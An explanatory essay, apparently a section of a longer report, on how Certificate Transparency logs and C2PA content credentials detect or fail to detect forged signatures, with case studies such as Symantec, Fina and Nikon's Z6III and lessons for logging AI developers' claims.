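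Removing an AI signer could be more disruptive than removing DigiNotar. Websites could buy a new certificate from a competitor within days, but a company with 100,000 chips from one maker can't replace them in a week. If that maker's main key leaked, a regulator would have to choose between accepting statements it couldn't trust and leaving honest companies unable to prove their claims. Separate keys for each generation of chips would limit the damage, but only if the maker kept them on separate systems. DigiNotar had many keys, and one password gave the intruder access to nearly all of the servers that used them. Developers could also get important claims signed by two unrelated organisations, so that losing one signer wouldn't leave them without evidence.

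Auditors of AI companies should learn from DigiNotar's auditors too. A certificate of good management would be weak evidence that outsiders can't get into the signing system. In a better audit, the auditors would try to forge a signature and then check whether the company noticed.

A signer also needs a reliable record of what it has signed. If an auditor has signed 400 genuine safety reports and an intruder signs five false ones and deletes the evidence, the auditor can't blocklist the five because it doesn't know they exist. It can publish a list of the 400 and tell everyone to reject the rest, but only if it kept the list somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. DigiNotar could switch to rejecting unlisted certificates in September because its administrative records were separate from its signing servers. The auditor should also list a hash of each report instead of a serial number, so that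 a false report can't pass under the number of a genuine one.

With a private list, everyone still depends on the auditor to keep it honestly and to notice when something is wrong. DigiNotar's daily check had stopped working, and nobody outside the company could run it. ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (November 2011) described a plan by Langley and Ben Laurie to put web certificates in a public log, where domain owners could look for false ones themselves.

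## How Certificate Transparency exposes wrongly issued certificates

Langley and Laurie's plan became Certificate Transparency, which they and Emilia Kasper specified in RFC 6962 in 2013. All the major browsers now support it. Browsers refuse certificates that lack proof of logging, so an intruder like the one who broke into DigiNotar would have to log a false Google certificate where Google could find it. In practice, the proof is only a log operator's signed promise to publish the certificate.

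### From the certificate authority to the browser

Suppose a bank asks a certificate authority (CA) for a certificate. The CA first creates a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a "poison" field that makes browsers reject it. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log operator checks that it leads back to a CA the operator recognises, and stores the whole chain of signatures so that the CA can't avoid blame by logging only part of it. The CA also can't dismiss a bad precertificate as a draft, because RFC 6962 treats it as seriously as a bad certificate.

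The operator's server immediately returns a signed timestamp, which commits the operator to adding the certificate to the log within a fixed period, typically 24 hours. The CA copies the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the bank, whose web server needs no new software.

A proof that the certificate is in the log would be better than a promise to add it, but getting one would take too long. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains that if an operator published one signed version of the log a day, a website would wait 12 hours on average for its certificate. Websites normally get certificates within seconds, and a site whose certificate has expired is offline until it gets a new one.

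When somebody visits the bank's website, the browser checks the timestamps using a built-in list of log operators' public keys. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. At least two organisations must run those logs. Apple requires the same numbers. The rule for longer certificates matters little now, because certificates issued since 15 March 2026 can last at most 200 days, as DeBlasio (2026) notes in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*.

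Chrome stops requiring timestamps when its list of logs is more than 70 days old, since an old list may not include the logs that CAs now use. This lets outdated browsers keep connecting to sites, but someone who could block a victim's updates for that long could also disable the check.

Google's rules for CAs once let a CA leave a certificate out of the logs, although Chrome would reject the certificate. DigiCert, a large CA, tells its customers that it must now log every publicly trusted certificate. The security company Encryption Consulting traces the change to a June 2026 update of Google's rules. The requirement should help people whose software trusts the same CAs as Chrome but doesn't check timestamps.

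Finally, a monitor has to read the logs. It downloads all the new entries, checks that they match what the operator signed, and searches for particular names. According to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026), CAs issue tens of millions of certificates a day. Many domain owners therefore pay a company to monitor the logs for them. The company can tell the bank about a new certificate, but only the bank knows whether it requested it.

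### A log with eight certificates

Each log is a tree of hashes, like the one that Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues propose for training data. Suppose it holds eight certificates, numbered 0 to 7. The log's software hashes them to get H₀ to H₇, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair:

H₀₁ = H( H₀ ‖ H₁ ), H₂₃ = H( H₂ ‖ H₃ ), H₄₅ = H( H₄ ‖ H₅ ), H₆₇ = H( H₆ ‖ H₇ )

It does the same with the results until one hash, the root, remains:

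H₀₋₃ = H( H₀₁ ‖ H₂₃ ), H₄₋₇ = H( H₄₅ ‖ H₆₇ )

root = H( H₀₋₃ ‖ H₄₋₇ )

(The real formula adds a 0 byte before each certificate and a 1 byte before each pair, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a certificate.) The operator signs the root together with the time and the number of entries.

To prove that certificate 5 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: H₄, H₆₇ and H₀₋₃. The person checking already has the certificate, so they can calculate H₅ and work upwards:

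1. H₄ and H₅ give H₄₅.
2. H₄₅ and H₆₇ give H₄₋₇.
3. H₀₋₃ and H₄₋₇ give the root.

If the result matches the signed root, this inclusion proof shows that the certificate is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, a proof for a log with a billion certificates needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

An inclusion proof applies to only one version of the log, so the operator could still remove the certificate the next day. A monitor can detect this by asking for a consistency proof, which shows that a later version contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. Suppose the log had six certificates yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root was H( H₀₋₃ ‖ H₄₅ ). The operator supplies H₀₋₃, H₄₅ and H₆₇. The monitor uses the first two to reproduce yesterday's root and all three to reproduce today's. If the operator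 had altered certificate 2 overnight, H₀₋₃ would have changed, and the operator could not supply hashes that produced both roots. With a billion certificates, the proof needs at most 31 hashes.

### Two versions of the same log

A consistency proof only compares versions of a tree that the same reader has seen. A dishonest operator could keep two trees, one with a false certificate for the bank and one without it, and show the bank only the second, which is called a split view. Each tree could grow correctly for years. More simply, the operator could sign a timestamp for the false certificate and never add the certificate to any tree. Because browsers require timestamps from two organisations, a CA would need help from two dishonest log operators.

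In RFC 6962's design, browsers would catch split views by "gossiping", or exchanging the signed roots they had received. Two conflicting roots with the same operator's signature would prove that the operator had cheated. The specification left the details to another document. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) described three methods, but the draft expired that July. According to Educated Guesswork, no browser is known to have adopted gossip.

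One obstacle is that browsers have no ordinary way to find and contact each other, especially through home routers and firewalls. Another is privacy, because a browser that asks a log for an inclusion proof reveals which certificate it is checking, and therefore which website its user is visiting (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, *SoK*, 2022). It is also unclear what the browser should do if the check fails. agwa.name (2018) points out that by then it is too late to stop the connection, and that a warning about a misbehaving log would baffle most people.

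Treitz and Künnemann found that Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Brave all accept the timestamps without asking for an inclusion proof. In the revised specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge that this means people have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Only the original specification, which browsers still use, claims that logs need no trust, although Educated Guesswork attributes that claim to the revision too.

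Browser makers therefore choose which logs to trust, and they accept logs from only seven or eight operators, by Treitz and Künnemann's count. Google also checks whether operators keep some of their promises. Chrome had been checking the signature on each promise but not whether the operator kept it, so Stark and Thompson designed the first version of these checks in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (2020).

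DeBlasio (2023) explains in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* that, with default security settings, Chrome now selects a small proportion of connections and asks Google about a timestamp from each. The query could match many timestamps, so Google can't tell which one Chrome is checking. If Google should know the timestamp but doesn't, Chrome sends Google the certificate and the website's name. With enhanced protection on, Chrome sends these details for all the selected connections, and with Safe Browsing off, it sends nothing.

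If Chrome audits each connection with probability p, and an attacker uses an unlogged certificate on n connections, Treitz and Künnemann give the chance of detection as

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand, an attack on 5,000 connections would have a 99.3% chance of being detected, but an attack on ten would have only a 1% chance. Auditing should catch mass surveillance like the attack on Gmail users in Iran, but it does little to protect a single journalist targeted by a government. The attacker may also be able to block the victim's report to Google, and everyone has to trust Google to run the audit honestly.

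Treitz and Künnemann also used a program called Tamarin to search a mathematical model of the system for attacks. They found that the basic system reliably identifies a guilty CA only if the log operators are honest. Auditing removes the need for honest operators but requires an honest auditor. With gossip, browsers would share signed roots without the certificates, so a monitor could prove that a log operator had cheated but not that a CA had issued a false certificate. Likewise, if outsiders could see only the root of an AI log, they could catch an operator rewriting it but couldn't tell which developer had made a false claim.

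### Symantec's test certificates

Chrome first required logging only for extended validation certificates, which involve more checks on the buyer. On 14 September 2015, a CA owned by the security company Symantec issued a precertificate of this kind for google.com without Google's permission. Google found it in the logs, as Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) report in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*.

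Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates, covering Google, Opera and three other organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's staff then found more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec admitted to 164 more certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Like DigiNotar, Symantec didn't know what it had signed, but in Symantec's case outsiders could check the logs.

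The practice had gone on since April 2009, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, although test certificates for unregistered domains didn't break the industry's rules until April 2014. Most of Symantec's certificates didn't have to be logged because they weren't premium, so Google ordered Symantec to log all its certificates from June 2016. Sleevi thought that logging them all earlier might have exposed the problem sooner.

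In January 2017, a post on a Mozilla mailing list drew attention to further questionable certificates. An investigation then showed that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known about their security weaknesses for some time. In *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's existing system altogether. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert.

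Symantec, whose brands included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, was much larger than DigiNotar, so browser makers phased out its certificates slowly. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome first stopped accepting new certificates from the old system, then those from before June 2016, and finally all of them. The last stage began in October 2018, about 15 months after Google settled on the plan. This suggests that even a large signer can be removed, although a regulator would need a replacement ready and more than a year to complete the change.

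### Eighteen months of unread entries

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had made them for internal testing, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

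Fina put the certificates in the public logs. It revoked five of them within 33 minutes, which suggests that someone at Fina noticed at least some of the mistakes. The other seven remained valid for between nine days and more than three months. Nobody outside Fina reported the problem until a post appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

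Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice, since it runs its own logs and sells a service that alerts customers to new certificates. But its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses. It also hadn't turned on alerts for some of its domains, because it received too many to review by hand and hadn't filtered them properly. Even after the Hacker News post, its staff misjudged two reports submitted through its official channel for security problems.

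Nobody acted on the entries for 18 months, until Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a Mozilla discussion group on 3 September that three of the certificates were still valid. Microsoft moved to block them that evening, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning. Once people started looking, they also found a suspicious certificate for an address belonging to Oracle and several for internal addresses that no public CA should certify.

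The harm was probably small. An attacker would have needed a certificate's private key and control over the victim's connection, and Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack. Chrome, Firefox, Apple devices and Android didn't trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included it.

Cloudflare still considers itself lucky that the certificates appeared in the logs. Most software that uses its address service doesn't require log timestamps, so it would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had kept them out of the logs. Chrome's new logging rule for CAs wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Fina wasn't on Chrome's list. Fina's explanation described publication in the logs as a result of its error, but Cloudflare pointed out that the error was issuing the certificates.

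Certificate Transparency couldn't have stopped Fina from signing the certificates. It made the mistake visible, but depended on someone reading the log to recognise it and on Microsoft to punish or block the signer. RFC 6962 warns that a timestamp doesn't make a certificate genuine, since the domain owner may not have checked the log and the CA may refuse to revoke the certificate. An AI company that logged its safety claims could likewise keep a false one public for 18 months if everyone assumed someone else was checking the log.

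### When the logs themselves fail

Log operators have made mistakes too. In May 2020, Apple stopped accepting new timestamps from a DigiCert log because the log's signing key might have been stolen. Apple still counted the log's older timestamps, although a thief with the key could have backdated new ones, much as DigiNotar's intruder could have backdated certificates. But Apple also required each certificate to have at least one timestamp from a log it still approved, so a stolen key alone wouldn't have been enough to get a certificate accepted.

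Smaller faults can also end a log. In August 2023, another DigiCert log had to close because a single bit in one entry had changed. Append-only logs are designed to stop operators from quietly changing entries, so DigiCert couldn't simply correct the error. That November, an outage caused Cloudflare's log to miss the publication deadline for thousands of certificates. Educated Guesswork, which describes both cases, blames the design. Operators must promise to publish within a day, so an outage longer than 24 hours makes them break the rules even if they lose nothing.

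Apple allows older logs up to 24 hours to add a certificate they have promised to include, but gives logs in the newer "static" format only one minute. Static logs publish the tree as ordinary files, which take fewer resources to copy and serve. With the one-minute limit, a false certificate should appear in public almost at once. A dishonest log operator could still break the promise, and the domain owner would still have to check the logs for false certificates.

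Educated Guesswork argues that the tree is largely unnecessary because browsers never check it, and that operators could simply sign each certificate to confirm they had seen it, then publish a list. This is a fair criticism of how browsers use the logs, but the tree lets monitors check efficiently that an operator hasn't changed old entries.

The Merkle tree could be more useful for AI than for web certificates. A log of major model releases might have a few hundred entries a year, so every regulator and newspaper could keep a full copy. A developer could wait a day before release and supply proof that the entry is in the log, instead of the log's promise to add it. Customers who checked the proof would reveal only which model they were using, not their browsing history.

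### How Chrome made logging compulsory

CAs had little reason to log their certificates voluntarily. Logging took work and mainly made a CA's own mistakes easier to find, and it didn't protect the CA's customers from certificates wrongly issued by other CAs.

Google overcame this by making the system easy to join and then refusing certificates that weren't part of it. Because of the timestamps, websites didn't have to change anything or wait. Chrome began requiring logging for premium certificates in 2015 and for Symantec's in 2016. In July 2018 it extended the requirement to all public certificates issued after that April, as the American government notice *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* (2018) records. Apple followed in October. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* (2021) says Chrome's large market share made the system effectively compulsory,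 since few websites could accept losing most of their visitors.

The gradual approach was important because Google was taking a risk too. If Chrome had blocked half the web on the first day, people would have switched to another browser. Google could carry out its threat only when most CAs were ready.

Google also had unusual power over the resulting system. At first, every certificate needed a timestamp from one of Google's own logs. Hardenize welcomed the end of that rule in April 2022 in *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy*, but Google still decides which logs Chrome accepts. Its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires log operators to apply and then keep meeting its conditions.

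### Who could enforce this for AI

Nobody in AI is in quite the same position as Chrome. A browser stands between nearly every website and its visitors, checks certificates in a fraction of a second, and can hurt a CA's business by rejecting its certificates. A model-sharing site could refuse files without signed records, but developers could publish those files elsewhere, and companies that keep their weights secret don't need such a site. Cloud companies could refuse to run undocumented models, but some of them also develop AI, and a developer with its own data centre could ignore them.

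Apple's and Google's app stores are probably the closest equivalent to the browsers that reject unlogged certificates. They could reject any AI app whose developer hadn't logged its model and safety tests. But people can also use chatbots through a website, and business customers connect their software directly to the developer's servers. An app store could confirm that a log entry exists, but not that those servers run the model the entry describes.

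Governments have more legal power because they can require records from every company that sells in their market. But they act slowly. A fine might come two years after a violation, while a browser can block a page immediately. The best substitute for browser enforcement may be a law that requires the records, combined with cloud companies and large customers whose software automatically rejects models without them. Even this would miss a model that a developer only uses internally. The web has the same gap, because a company can privately issue certificates for its own computers and keep them out of public logs, and browsers elsewhere never receive them.

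Google also had a good motive for enforcing the rules, because attackers often impersonated its websites. An AI company that ran an app store or a cloud service would judge its own records as well as its competitors', and a false record would usually not harm it.

Finding someone who can recognise a false entry is even harder. Only some entries have a good equivalent of the domain owner.

| False entry in an AI log | Who would recognise it | Would they object? |
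|---|---|---|
| A doctored model under a laboratory's name | The laboratory | Yes, to protect its name |
| A safety report that the named auditor never wrote | The auditor | Yes, for the same reason |
| Too low a figure for rented computing power | The cloud company | Perhaps, but the developer is its customer |
| A list of training data with some books missing | The developer's staff | Only if they are willing to expose their employer |
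| The wrong model hash for a chatbot | The developer's staff | Only if they are willing to expose their employer |

A log would therefore work well against outsiders who forge a laboratory's or auditor's signature. It would work less well against a dishonest developer, because the people who know the truth usually work for the developer. If outside organisations signed more of the entries, more entries would have somebody with a reason to watch them.

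### Signatures that must last for decades

Web certificates expire within 200 days, so their signatures need to resist forgery for only that long. Signatures on AI records may have to resist it for much longer. An author might sue over training data ten years after a model's release, or a treaty inspector in 2045 might need to know what a government declared in 2026.

A large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures that most websites use today. One replacement is ML-DSA, a signature standard from the US standards agency NIST. Its security relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's draft plan *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024) would disallow the older methods after 2035.

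Switching to a new algorithm protects only records signed after the switch, because a signature from 2026 remains only as secure as the algorithm that produced it. Relying on ML-DSA alone until 2045 would also be rash, since somebody may find a faster way to solve the lattice problems its security depends on.

If somebody learns to forge a developer's signature in 2040, they could invent a confession and date it 2026. The developer could also disown a genuine confession by saying that anyone might have forged it. A log protects well against both, because its tree depends on hashes, which quantum computers threaten much less than they threaten signatures. If libraries and regulators in several countries keep copies of the 2026 root, a forger can't add an entry to that year's tree. If the tree includes the developer's signature, this proves that the signature existed before forgery became possible.

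This works only if people start making copies before the old signatures fail. Developers could also sign each record twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, a 2024 NIST standard that relies only on hashes, so that a forger would have to break both. The web's logs aren't a good model for long-term storage, because each covers certificates that expire within a set period and its operator can retire it afterwards. An AI log would need an archive that remains available after its operator and the developers it covers are gone.

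The new signatures are also much larger. According to a draft on Merkle Tree Certificates from the IETF, which sets internet standards, a current signature can take as little as 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420. A typical secure connection involves about five signatures: one from the website, two from CAs and two from log operators. With ML-DSA, their combined size would grow from 320 bytes to about 12,100.

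Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of this. A CA puts its certificates in a tree and signs the root, and browsers download recent roots in advance. A website then sends an inclusion proof instead of the signatures from CAs and log operators. For a tree of a billion certificates, the proof is 960 bytes, less than half the size of one ML-DSA signature. A browser without a recent root would still need a larger certificate with signatures.

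The change would also make logging part of issuing a certificate, so a CA could no longer issue one without logging it. AI developers could do the same by making a model's log entry part of the file customers need to run it. This would work only if customers' software rejected files without a valid entry.

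## How far signed content credentials resist forgery

C2PA's content credentials use much the same cryptography as web certificates, but photographs have no good equivalent of the two checks that make Certificate Transparency work. Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, and domain owners can recognise false ones. Most people see pictures in apps that don't require a signature, and often only the person who made a fake knows for certain that it is fake.

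### Inside a content credential

A content credential contains statements, called assertions, about things such as the camera's model, the time of capture or a later edit. In C2PA's specification, the software that produces the file gathers the assertions into a "claim" and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the software usually stores inside the image file.

The manifest also has to be tied to one picture, or a forger could move a genuine manifest to a fake. The strict method, a "hard binding", is a cryptographic hash of the file's bytes. The hash leaves out the manifest's own bytes, because the manifest sits in the same file and can't contain a hash of itself. The hash stops matching if a forger repaints part of the picture, but also if a website recompresses the file to save space.

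A "soft binding" uses a watermark or a perceptual hash instead, and these usually survive recompression. If a website has removed the manifest, a checker can use either one to look up a stored copy. Soft bindings are easier to forge, though. Nemecek and colleagues cite attacks in which a forger crafts a different image with a matching hash, so that the fake is linked to a real photograph's record. A soft match is a good way to find a record, but the checker should then compare the picture in the record with the one they were sent.

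When a newspaper crops a photograph, its software can make a new manifest that lists the original as an "ingredient". A reader can then follow the link from the newspaper's signature back to the camera's.

The table simplifies three possible records in C2PA's format. The two for AI images come from the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues.

| | Photograph | AI image, honest record | AI image, misleading record |
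|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Created | Created | Edited |
| Source type | Digital capture | Trained algorithmic media | Left out |
| Device or software | A camera | Stable Diffusion XL | "PhotoEditor/2.0" |
| Does the signature verify? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Who gets a signing certificate

C2PA has a trust list of certificate authorities, similar to a browser's. These authorities issue certificates to products, such as a phone or an editing program. According to C2PA, a product must first pass a conformance and security evaluation, and its maker may have to supply evidence from the hardware. C2PA previously used an interim list, which it planned to freeze on 1 January 2026 so that companies would move to the stricter system.

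Each certificate records the product's security level. The programme began with two levels, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* names Google's Pixel 10 phone as the first device to reach the higher one.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis co-written by an employee of America's National Security Agency, found that the evaluation relies largely on what companies report about their own products. Nobody examines the source code or tests how the product behaves. DigiNotar passed its audits every year, so a certificate based on paperwork should offer little reassurance.

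### The Nikon camera that signed an AI image

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released a software update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. The company aimed the service mainly at media organisations and others who need a high level of trust. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a serious flaw.

Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned a Z6III, had found that the camera would sign a picture it hadn't taken. Its multiple-exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one, accepted a picture from another camera as a layer, and the Z6III signed the result as its own. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* stresses that Horshack did not have to crack the camera's cryptography. With more effort, he also got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

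Nikon announced on 5 September that it had suspended the service. The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing certificates to more cameras, but a camera that already had one could keep signing if its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud. Later that month Nikon told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. It also switched off its own verification service for all its cameras, according to heise's *Photo news*.

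A forgery from a Nikon Z6III had the same kind of valid signature as a real photograph, so Nikon could not reject the forgeries without also rejecting real photographs, and honest photographers lost their proof of authenticity. Mozilla faced a similar choice with the certificate authority DigiNotar and also rejected all of the certificates.

Even this didn't stop other companies' software from accepting the forgeries. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that C2PA's software could check whether an authority had revoked a certificate, but checking tools didn't use this feature by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images correctly failed. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

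Golaszewski and colleagues date the actual revocation to November 2025. When they tested the AI image in 2026, Adobe's checker still marked its signature as valid. Another tool, Verifieddit, marked it as invalid, but neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy, because asking an authority about one camera's certificate reveals that somebody is looking at a picture from that camera. Golaszewski and colleagues object, convincingly, that a checker could avoid this by downloading a list of all revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids. Browsers often skipped the same kind of check in 2011, so C2PA had good reason to expect that checkers would skip this one too.

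Nikon's service had still not returned by 25 August 2026, when *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), a post on the fan site Nikon Rumors, mentioned it. The Z6III received another update on 14 October. The list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) covers overexposed photographs and renamed menus, but not credentials.

### Wrong dates and places under a valid signature

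A forger can sometimes change the information shown with a photograph without altering its signature. Cameras can get a timestamp from an outside authority to show when they signed a picture. Golaszewski and colleagues found that nothing in the signed data refers to this timestamp, so a forger can replace it. An honest authority signs only the current time, so a replacement should mostly make old pictures look new, which could help someone pass off a photograph of last year's flood as today's.

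Locations can be even easier to change. C2PA lets a device leave some parts of a file outside the hash so that a photographer can delete sensitive details later. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS coordinates outside the hash. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the coordinates in one of its photographs, and a checker displayed the false location with no warning. A genuine photograph of a riot could therefore have the wrong city in both its caption and its metadata.

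Unaltered files can also fail verification later. An image from a trial by Arizona's secretary of state passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They are a problem for election offices because American law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

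Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. That may be too sweeping for a news agency that receives files directly from its own photographers and runs its own checks, but it is sound advice for a court that receives a file from a stranger. Most of these faults are fixable. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification incorporate some of their suggestions, although version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the rest.

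### Valid records that don't mention AI

Better checks for revoked certificates and altered dates would not expose a signer who simply leaves something out. Nemecek and colleagues tested this with 500 images from the AI model Stable Diffusion XL. They turned off the model's own watermark and kept one set of images unmarked. They then added Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in an image, and prepared six more sets:

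- watermarked images with no manifest
- watermarked images with an honest manifest
- watermarked images with a misleading manifest
- three further sets with the misleading manifest, which they had first compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot

The test used 3,500 images. Each of the 2,000 misleading manifests described an edit in a photo program and left out the source type, as C2PA's specification allowed. All of them had valid signatures. In a further test with one image, the public Content Credentials Verify website identified it as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but showed it as the work of a human editor when it carried the misleading one.

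The site did warn that it didn't recognise the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. They expect a certificate from a listed authority would remove the warning. They also argue that someone could open an AI image in Photoshop, make a small edit and export it with a valid record of human editing. Both claims are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

Their proposed remedy is to check the manifest and watermark together. If the manifest is valid but doesn't disclose AI, and the image has an AI watermark, the software reports a contradiction. It counts a watermark as present if at least 75% of the bits match, or 192 of 256. An unmarked image should match about 128 by chance, with a standard deviation of

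√256 / 2 = 8

so the threshold is eight standard deviations above chance. If the bits behave like coin tosses, fewer than one unmarked image in a quadrillion would reach it. Every watermarked image stayed well above the threshold, with at least 90% of its bits correct even after cropping or the simulated screenshot. The combined check classified all 3,500 images correctly.

This perfect score is weak evidence of how well the method works on images found online, because the researchers had added the watermarks themselves, knew how to read them, and didn't try to remove them. They cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarks. An image from one of the others could carry a misleading manifest and still pass both checks. The test also included no real photographs retouched with AI. If a retouching tool watermarks the whole picture, the software may report a contradiction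 in a photograph that is almost entirely real.

The combined check is still worth having because it requires little beyond existing tools. It should catch people who run a picture from a major AI service through an editor without thinking about the watermark. Determined forgers would remove the mark or choose a generator that doesn't add one.

### Signing at the sensor

Signing pictures earlier inside the camera could also give its owner less opportunity to insert a false one. Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, argues that researchers should put less effort into marking AI-generated pictures and sound, and more into signing real recordings as early as possible. In a digital camera, light produces electric charges in the sensor, and a converter turns these into numbers. Kherraz would put a signing chip immediately after the converter. Each chip would have its own key, and manufacturers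 would need a licence to use the design.

In principle this would block the method Horshack used, because the chip would sign only what came from the sensor. Kherraz also makes a good political argument that governments can regulate a limited number of camera makers more easily than every AI model.

His Blu-ray precedent is less reassuring. Companies need a licence and secret keys to make Blu-ray players, and the licensing body can revoke stolen keys. But hackers published keys within about a year of the first players going on sale, and people still pirate films. A stolen camera key would do less damage if each camera had its own key and checkers looked for revoked ones.

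Apple now sells something close to Kherraz's proposal. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the pixel data at the sensor. Apple's servers then turn the data into a finished picture and sign that too. The second signature is needed because phones process their pictures heavily, so a signature on the raw data would not match the finished picture. But people then have to trust Apple's servers, including with the photographer's anonymity.

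#### Photographs of screens

Even a camera with a perfect signing chip will sign a photograph of an AI-generated image shown on a good screen. Developers raised this objection to Apple's design, and Kherraz himself calls it a potential major flaw. He suggests recording depth, since a screen is flat, or training software to recognise screens and prints.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* already includes a depth check, which Sony says can verify that a camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images, and the signing licence costs $24.99 a year. A news agency would want to know how often the check fails, particularly for distant landscapes, where everything is far from the lens. A scene staged with actors in borrowed uniforms could also pass the check, since the actors are three-dimensional, and Sony makes clear that it doesn't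 verify whether a photograph shows what someone claims it shows.

#### Edited pictures and open-source software

Newspapers crop, brighten or resize nearly every picture they print, and each edit breaks the hard binding. Kherraz's answer is to let readers tap the picture and compare it with the signed original. This works for a brightened landscape but is dangerous if the newspaper blurred a witness's face, because the original would reveal it. Sony lets photographers show the editing history without revealing the original, but readers then have to rely on Sony's analysis. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the newspaper only cropped and blurred a signed photograph.

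Recording edits also creates a problem for open-source programs. Anyone can rewrite such a program to add a face to a picture but record the edit as a change in brightness. Its signature would therefore be weak evidence of how a picture was edited, and a strict trust list would favour programs that run on a company's servers or prevent users from modifying them. This would put amateurs and small newsrooms that depend on free software at a serious disadvantage.

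The best solution is for the newspaper to sign the finished picture with its own key, whichever program it used. Readers would then trust the newspaper instead of the software. They would lose little, because they already have to trust the newspaper about the caption.

#### Privacy

If a camera signs every picture with the same key, anyone can connect an anonymous photograph of a protest to holiday pictures that the photographer posted under a real name. Sharing one key among thousands of cameras would hide the photographer, but if that key were stolen, it would cast doubt on thousands of people's pictures. Kherraz prefers to give each camera a set of keys and have it sign each picture with one chosen at random.

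Giving a camera several signing keys protects its owner's anonymity less than it seems to. Suppose a camera has 50 keys and its owner posts 200 pictures. Each key will have signed about four of them, so an investigator could still link most of the pictures in small groups, and one holiday picture could reveal who took the others in its group. Using a new key for every photograph would be much safer, although the authority that issues the keys might still know who owns the camera.

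Photographers can also choose not to sign their pictures, but this protects them only while people accept unsigned ones. Dissidents shouldn't have to risk their safety by signing in order to be believed. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

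#### Who expects a signature

Few people expect a picture to carry credentials, so a forger can delete the manifest and raise little suspicion. Organisations can avoid this problem by requiring signatures on their own files. A news agency, for example, can issue its photographers cameras that sign each picture and question any unsigned file from them.

In May 2026, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system that issues certificates, adds timestamps and checks a picture's history. It supports two camera models. Britain's Government Communications service (2026) said in October that it was trialling credentials on its own content.

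heise worries that the market is fragmenting, because Sony works with the Associated Press, Canon with Reuters and Nikon with Agence France-Presse. This hardly matters to a picture editor who knows which cameras the agency's photographers carry. It matters more to readers, who see pictures from all three agencies and can't be expected to learn three systems.

### What social networks do with credentials

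Most readers see news pictures on a social network, which can remove the credentials or hide them. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a notice in the description. That month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that five platforms had labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-made posts it had placed on them. Both tests used AI-made material, but a network that ignores the credentials on an AI video is unlikely to show those on a journalist's photograph.

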